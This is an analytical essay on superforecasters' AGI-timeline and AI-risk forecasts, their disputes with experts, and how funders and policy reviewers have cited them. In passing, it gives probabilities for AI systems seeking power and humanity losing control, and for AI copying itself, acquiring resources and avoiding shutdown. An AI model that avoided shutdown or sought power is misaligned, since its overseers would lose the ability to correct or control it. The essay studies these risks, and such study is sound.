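Superforecasters reviewed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits the argument for this risk into six premises, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. Open Philanthropy gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract for the reviews and for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

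The superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another as a team, and more superforecasters joined in. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares their final medians, from May 2023, with the original estimates:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
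| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses control altogether | 40% | 5% |
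| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises, which cover whether people can build such AI, whether they will want to, and how hard it is to make safe. Multiplying those three gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. We would expect the superforecasters' numbers on these technical premises to be low if ignorance of the technology had made them complacent. The last three premises, which cover what happens next, multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. Much of what happens next depends on whether people and institutions would stop a dangerous system in time, which is closer to the subjects superforecasters know. But Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, where a forecasting record is hardly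 relevant.

The multiplication problem may also appear in the reviews, where the superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2% but their overall estimate was 1%. Some of the gap may come from multiplying medians, but it still suggests that using only the step-by-step figures would have understated how worried these superforecasters were.

Good Judgment labelled some of the reviewers as AI experts and others as non-experts. Looking at the two groups separately could have shown whether superforecasters who know the technology answer differently from those who don't, but Carlsmith's comparison uses only the median of all the reviewers.

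The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, compared with 80% for the first premise. The definitions differ, so both estimates can be right, although Carlsmith doubts that the difference in wording justifies so large a gap. Superforecasters in the XPT's follow-up survey had given only a 13% chance that AI able to fully substitute for human labour would exist by 2070. A reader could therefore quote 13%, 40% or 80% as "the superforecasters' view" of advanced AI by 2070.

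Carlsmith lowered his risk estimate only a little in response. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' bare numbers on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried. But he also noticed a problem with judging superforecasters by their arguments, which is that people often agree on which considerations matter but disagree about how much weight each deserves. Weighting is hard to defend in writing, and it may be what good forecasters do best. If so, unimpressive written reasons are weaker evidence against a superforecaster's AGI date than they seem.

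### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, partly because critics had said that XPT participants never properly engaged with each other. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Several in this second group also had strong forecasting records, so the debate did not simply set forecasting skill against expertise.

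The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. Participants read background material, argued online, and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Sceptics could also question AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere in three one-hour sessions.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
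| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
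| The same, between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Participants' views barely changed. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each side could state the other's best arguments well. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. A version of the study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

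The sceptics gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the worried group did. However, someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both give that answer. The two groups' answers about economic growth and about AI displacing humans suggest that they had very different timetables in mind.

The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans is about 350 years after the date by which they were almost sure of very capable AI. Asked to explain the gap, some of them told Rosenberg and colleagues that AI might master 95% of mental tasks and still need people for the rest, and that robots would lag behind. They also thought AI might run out of useful training data, with only limited gains left from text. Or people might build powerful AI and decide not to use it widely, which the median sceptic gave about a one in five chance of happening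 by 2100. The worry about training data looks much weaker after the maths results of 2026. The points about robots and people's choices have held up better, and a generalist is well placed to judge at least the one about people's choices.

Some sceptics said when a question was too technical for them. Asked about the future price of computing power, one wrote, "I’m operating completely outside of my area of expertise here", and another relied on crude estimates of current trends. They deserve credit for their honesty, but the price of computing is an important input to many forecasts of AGI's arrival.

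The two sides also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes, but saw only a 1% chance of that.

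The project concerned risk more than dates. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so it would be wrong to treat the nine as typical superforecasters. But the project does show that some superforecasters can study the arguments for AI risk for 80 hours, understand them, and remain unconvinced.

### What participants say about one another

People who have worked with superforecasters describe them less favorably. These accounts are testimony, each based on the forecasters its author happened to meet.

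McCluskey, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, saw only a small part of the XPT and noticed nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. That may reflect the groups he was in, because the organisers say their experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. He thought 59 questions spread the discussions too thinly. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was just more hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

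McCluskey did succeed with one person, who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation, this person began to think the problem might be solvable. In his case, the forecast did rest on a gap in technical knowledge, but a reading suggestion was enough to fill it.

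Other participants agree that the discussions were thin but disagree about who lacked knowledge. One, replying to Carlsmith, wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that the estimates took much less effort than people assume. Another broadly shared McCluskey's criticism but "from the opposite direction", because they found that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. If both are right, all of the XPT's AI forecasts deserve less weight, and the experts' forecasts should be discounted at least as much as the superforecasters'.

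The harshest account comes from a former Metaculus employee in the 2026 forum exchange that Larsen started. This person had often asked superforecasters and professional forecasters when they expected AGI, and often found that they knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI might transform the world and had no interest in them. The former employee had since lost faith in forecasting as a cause and moved to other work, which could have affected how they remembered these conversations. It is also unclear how many of the forecasters held the superforecaster title. Another person, who endorsed criticism in the same exchange as "a superforecaster", later clarified that they had a comparable record but not the title.

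The Forecasting Research Institute picked the sceptics in its adversarial collaboration partly for the quality of their reasoning, which may explain why the project seems to conflict with this account. According to the institute's summary, the sceptics also tended to spend more time on each question than the worried group and to meet more deadlines. The best superforecasters may know the arguments well while many others have never looked at them. A median gives both kinds of forecaster equal weight, so it helps to know how long the people behind an AGI date spent on the question.

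The commenter who placed forecasting questions on a scale from geopolitics to chess was giving an opinion, not reporting experience. In an earlier discussion of the XPT, another forum user gave reasons that would put AI towards the chess end. The user argued that most people grow up with politics in the news and roughly understand how it works, which until recently wasn't true of AI, that political events have clearer base rates, and that AI forecasts concern systems that don't yet exist. An opponent replied that extinction by AI would involve a struggle between humans and machines, about which software developers have no special knowledge. That is a fair point about extinction, but it is less persuasive for AGI dates, which depend more on the technology itself.

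### Learning from experts

Superforecasters don't need to be specialists if they can read what specialists publish. The same opponent argued that superforecasters are good at combining other people's opinions, and that they had access to the same surveys of AI researchers as everyone else. At least some used these surveys, including the XPT team that tracked how researchers' expected dates had moved since 2016. This is a strong defence because published surveys, papers and test results contain much of what an outsider needs, although specialists still beat well-educated outsiders on nuclear proliferation.

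Forecasters who rely on published expert views can inherit the experts' errors, and surveys of AI researchers have tended to give late dates. Some of the best evidence is secret, because most people who can see AI companies' unreleased systems work at those companies. Superforecasters have also sometimes missed public news, as many apparently did with Google's Minerva in 2022. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. According to a leak that Astral Codex Ten cites, OpenAI had already spent about $63 million on GPT-4 by mid-2023. One commenter cautioned that low forecasts of growth fail sooner than high ones, so early misses can make cautious forecasters look worse than they are.

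Reading experts also helps only if the reader is willing to change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people how they would react if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. For the worried group, this was one of the most informative possible events. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven said it would not change their estimate at all. The sceptics would have learned more from other superforecasters changing their minds. One said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments weren't convincing now, their later conclusions might not be either. Larsen gives a similar reason for not deferring to superforecasters.

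## How funders and policymakers have used the forecasts

Funders and advisers have had access to superforecasters' AI forecasts since 2022. They have paid for them, cited them and occasionally acted on them. Only acting on a forecast, in the sense of doing something that a different forecast would have ruled out, is much evidence of trust. A funder can pay for a forecast to find out whether it is any good, and an adviser can quote a date without changing any advice.

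### Paying for forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the research on superforecasters and AI. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million over three years for research on forecasting methods, and added $10.1 million in February 2025, partly to make forecasts more relevant to policy. Its smaller awards included a $75,000 prize for the write-up of the XPT, a $150,000 grant for a debate between forecasters who disagreed about AI risk, and a $1.07 million grant for a panel of AI experts that appears to be LEAP. The five awards total about $17.7 million.

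Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how much weight it gives to superforecasters' AGI dates. The closest evidence is Carlsmith's response to reviews of his report on AI risk, in which he lowered his own estimate only a little. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also make forecasts, mostly about the results of their own grants, and check them later, but this doesn't commit them to accepting superforecasters' conclusions. It closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. We can't infer much about AGI dates from the closure, because the fund also paid for software, tournaments and general research.

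The best public example of forecasts influencing a funder's decision has little to do with when AGI will arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, the XPT partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. XPT participants had predicted that AI would soon get top marks on most existing benchmarks, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. Both findings were reasons to build new ones. Open Philanthropy spent $25 million on the resulting grants. The invitation begins by citing the surprisingly fast progress of models like GPT-4, so the XPT was probably one influence among several. The forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would master the existing benchmarks, but they were right about the direction, which was enough to support building new ones.

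The chief executive gave this example in reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), whose author was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year. The author estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and could not point to clearly better decisions as a result. Commenters disputed the figure. One, from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, said the centre had never received the millions attributed to it, and the author accepted the correction.

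A superforecaster who works at the charity Founders Pledge partly agreed with the author in a comment. They knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one, so paying for more precision seemed pointless. They thought the main benefit came from the process, because people have to work out where they disagree before they can agree on a number. That may be true of most questions, but forecasts of AGI by 2030 have differed by a factor of thirty, which is more than enough to change a decision.

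### Superforecasters as a jury

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, published the probabilities that entrants had to change, including a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043 and 60% by 2100. An argument that moved the first figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

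The fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, independently review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. Beckstead conceded that superforecasters had shown better accuracy only on shorter-term events, but he wanted them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people" because entrants might doubt that a fund that had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. This is a sensible use of superforecasters even if their skill doesn't transfer to AGI, because it depends mainly on their being fair-minded and having no stake in the answer.

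Deferring to the superforecasters would have changed the fund's outlook a great deal. A few months later, the XPT's follow-up survey used almost the same definition of AGI as the fund, and Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Beckstead had said his own annual probability of AGI would fall gradually to about half its starting level by 2100. If the decline is linear, his 60% by 2100 implies 20% by 2043, as he said, and about 41% by 2070. Scaling that curve down to 13% by 2070 gives the superforecasters about 6% by 2043. That is below the 10% at which the fund would have paid $500,000 and, by its own account, thought very differently about AI.

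The jury probably never had a chance to overrule anyone, because FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was open. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

### Clancy's choice between superforecasters and experts

The most detailed public case of someone at a funder choosing superforecasters over experts concerns biological risk rather than AGI dates. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science is still worthwhile if it also makes engineered pandemics possible sooner. He was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, but the views were his own.

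Clancy used the XPT forecasts to estimate the annual risk of human extinction once such pandemics become feasible. The superforecasters' answers implied a risk of 0.00016% a year, and the experts' implied 0.02286%, 143 times higher. Using the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. Using the superforecasters' figure, that threshold rises to about 20,000 to 100,000 years.

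Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters. One is that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst-scoring fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this skill as a sign of understanding other people's arguments, though superforecasters may simply know one another's opinions.

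Clancy also noticed that people who feared one kind of catastrophe tended to fear all of them. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Dangerous AI doesn't make asteroids more likely, so he suspects a general bias in one group or the other. He thinks the experts are more likely to be biased, because pessimists have a reason to make a career of studying catastrophes. He sees no similar reason why optimists would do well in forecasting tournaments.

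Individual XPT participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, so tournaments could favour people who are slow to expect a sharp break. That would make superforecasters' low estimates less reassuring for both pandemics and AGI.

His remaining reason is the forecasters' track records. He cites the study of development programmes, in which superforecasters estimated ranges better than academics, and a 2014 report for which Gary Ackerman asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The experts' probabilities add up to between 1.23 and 5.4 expected attacks, with a midpoint of 2.75. There was apparently one attack, which is closest to the low end. But if attacks happen independently and 2.75 is the right average, there is a 24% chance of one or none, so the result counts against the highest estimates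 but hardly against the middle ones.

Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at 75%. If the experts were right, he saw a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries had already been made, so that slowing science would not help, and a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. That leaves 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concluded that funders should generally pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. If he had thought the two groups equally likely to be right, the chance would have been 12.5%.

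Even if the superforecasters are probably right, the expected risk can be much higher than their estimate. A three-in-four chance that the annual risk is 0.00016%, as they estimate, and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.02286%, as the experts estimate, give an expected annual risk of about 0.0058%, or 36 times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' figure accounts for nearly all of that average, even though Clancy thinks it is probably wrong. He knew that the losses in the unlikely bad case could outweigh the gains in the others, but chose not to calculate the balance because he distrusts models that go so far beyond past experience.

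Little of this applies to AGI dates. A person who expects AGI in 2030 may welcome it, so a general bias towards pessimism would not explain an early date. Ackerman's experts were forecasting attacks by known groups, which is very different from forecasting a new technology.

### Old forecasts in new reviews

Advisers who summarise AGI forecasts have to decide how much each one counts. Epoch AI did this openly in a review that used forecasts from 2022 and early 2023. Its staff estimated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this particular question, and the review averaged their answers into weights:

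| Forecast | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra, author of an influential model of AGI dates | 15% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, author of a series of essays on AGI | 24% | 44% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Weighted combination | 25% | 57% | |

Epoch AI, whose staff study AI for a living, gave eight Samotsvety forecasters five times the weight of a survey of 738 published AI researchers. This is about as strong a preference for forecasting records over professional knowledge as anyone in the field has put into numbers. But the Samotsvety forecasters had also thought hard about AI, so the weights don't imply that Epoch AI would favor superforecasters in general. Epoch AI describes the weights as rough.

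The table omits the XPT's superforecasters, who put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 1%. If they had received the same weight as Samotsvety before rescaling, the combined probability would have fallen from 25% to about 11% under the method Epoch AI used for the table, which averages the logarithms of the odds. A plain average of the percentages would have given about 18%.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd's 2025 review for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes the XPT forecasts. Todd has since added Metaculus figures from February 2026, but the superforecasters' entry is still from 2022. Todd warns readers that this forecast came before ChatGPT, that the superforecasters lacked expertise in AI, and that some of their predictions about computing power had already proved wrong.

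Even so, the review wrongly describes the XPT, Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasts as using the same definition of AGI. Only the Metaculus definition requires a robot with general physical skills. Todd also gives Samotsvety's probability for 2030 as about 28%, but Samotsvety's own figure was 31%. Epoch AI got 28% by fitting a curve to each member's forecast, and Todd probably copied the number from Epoch's review.

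Readers can also easily mistake a shared date for agreement between forecasts that mean different things. In Todd's table, the superforecasters of 2022 give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2047. In LEAP's 2026 survey, 2047 is the superforecasters' median date, assuming that AGI arrives this century. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

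Todd's review gives some weight to every group rather than deferring to one, and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many experts expect it to take much longer. Todd compares this to 30% of experts saying a plane will explode and 70% saying it won't, which is a good reason not to board. Todd cites the superforecasters' date from the XPT, but the review's conclusion would be much the same without it.

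### Government and policy reports

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says it has advised senior US national security officials and AI companies, and has given presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written for governments, cites the institute's research. Superforecasters have also helped write the report, including Malcolm Murray, who leads a chapter and is interviewed in Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*.

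None of the chief executive's examples is a government decision that relied on superforecasters' AGI dates. Most concern biological risk, AI's forecasting ability, or its economic effects. The chief executive had good reason to mention such a decision, so the omission is some evidence that no well-known one exists, but it is not conclusive because much of the institute's work for governments is confidential. The chief executive also admitted being "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI's abilities. The institute is now using LEAP to look for people who forecast AI well, whatever their record on other subjects.

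The fullest policy review of AGI forecasts is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from RAND, a US research organisation that often advises the government. Language models drafted most of it, and four researchers directed and checked the work. On superforecasters, the researchers raise the familiar problems that nobody's AGI forecasts have been scored and that skill on short, precise questions may not transfer to AGI. They found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give superforecasters relative to AI researchers.

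RAND's researchers cite the lasting disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the XPT as a reason to doubt that skill at geopolitical forecasting transfers to AGI timelines. That inference seems too quick. At least one group must be wrong if they still disagree after months of argument, but it could be the experts.

RAND's researchers rate specific AGI dates as a weak signal, but the general move towards earlier dates as a strong one because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. However, these methods are less independent than they look. XPT teams cited Metaculus's changing forecasts and Cotra's model as reasons for their answers, and RAND's evidence for the trend includes Todd's review, which collects many of the same forecasts. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and can make the same mistakes.

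RAND's main advice is to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for, rather than to plan around a single year. It thinks governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also thinks governments should decide in advance which developments would make them change course, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI doing more than half of AI research.

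RAND's approach reduces the need to defer to anyone's dates but can't remove it. Governments can afford to prepare properly for only a limited number of scenarios, so a planner who includes AGI by 2030 has already judged it likely enough to justify the money. The approach works best for plans that can wait for a trigger. Training specialists or negotiating a treaty takes years, so starting only when the trigger comes may be too late.

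### Whether to use probabilities at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because nobody can estimate them reliably enough. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for AGI dates too. Without precedents or a tested theory of how AGI comes about, forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and a number such as 20.5% can make that judgement look like a measurement. Citizens asked to accept costly rules could fairly want a better justification than the median opinion of about 30 people.

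Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will transform society quickly. RAND cites their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), among other work, on the electrification of American factories, which raised productivity two to four decades after it began. If AI follows that pattern, governments will have time to respond to its economic effects as they appear, without needing an exact AGI date. RAND's researchers think the comparison has limits, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and a capable enough AI might help with its own adoption.

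A government that declines to estimate the probability of AGI still has to decide whether to take precautions. If it rejects a precaution because AGI is too speculative, it is acting as though the probability were too low to justify that precaution. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people challenge it. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive similarly argues that governments will probably spend billions of dollars responding to AI's economic effects and will listen to economists as they do, so a record of what economists and other groups predicted is useful.

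This reply shows that decisions involve probabilities, at least implicitly, but not that superforecasters' probabilities are accurate enough to use. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can still prefer precautions that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, which is close to what RAND recommends. Officials also need to know how much a particular policy would help, which a forecast of the date leaves out. Both RAND and the institute's chief executive therefore want more forecasts of what would happen under different policies.

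### How the choice of forecaster changes a decision

Much can depend on which forecasters a policymaker trusts. In October 2022, the XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, while Samotsvety gave 31% in January 2023. The two groups defined AGI differently, which explains some of the gap.

Suppose an official in early 2023 is considering a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent if AGI arrived by 2030. If it would work fully in that case and be useless otherwise, it is worth taking when the probability of AGI by 2030 is above 10%. The official combines the two forecasts in one of these ways:

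| Weight on XPT superforecasters / on Samotsvety | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 50% / 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 10% / 90% | 28% | 24% |

With a plain average of the probabilities, the official should take the precaution unless the XPT superforecasters get more than 70% of the weight. With an average of the log odds, giving them 37% is enough to rule the precaution out. An official who trusts the two groups equally would therefore prepare under the first method but not the second, and a good record in geopolitics doesn't show which method to use. Deciding to "trust superforecasters" doesn't determine whether to prepare either, because there are superforecasters on both sides.

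The decision also depends on how well the precaution works. If it would prevent only half the loss, the probability would have to exceed 20% to justify the precaution, and an even split would no longer be enough under either method.

For many other precautions, the official wouldn't have to choose between the groups. One that costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking even if the XPT figure is right, and one that costs more than 31% isn't worth taking even if Samotsvety's is right.
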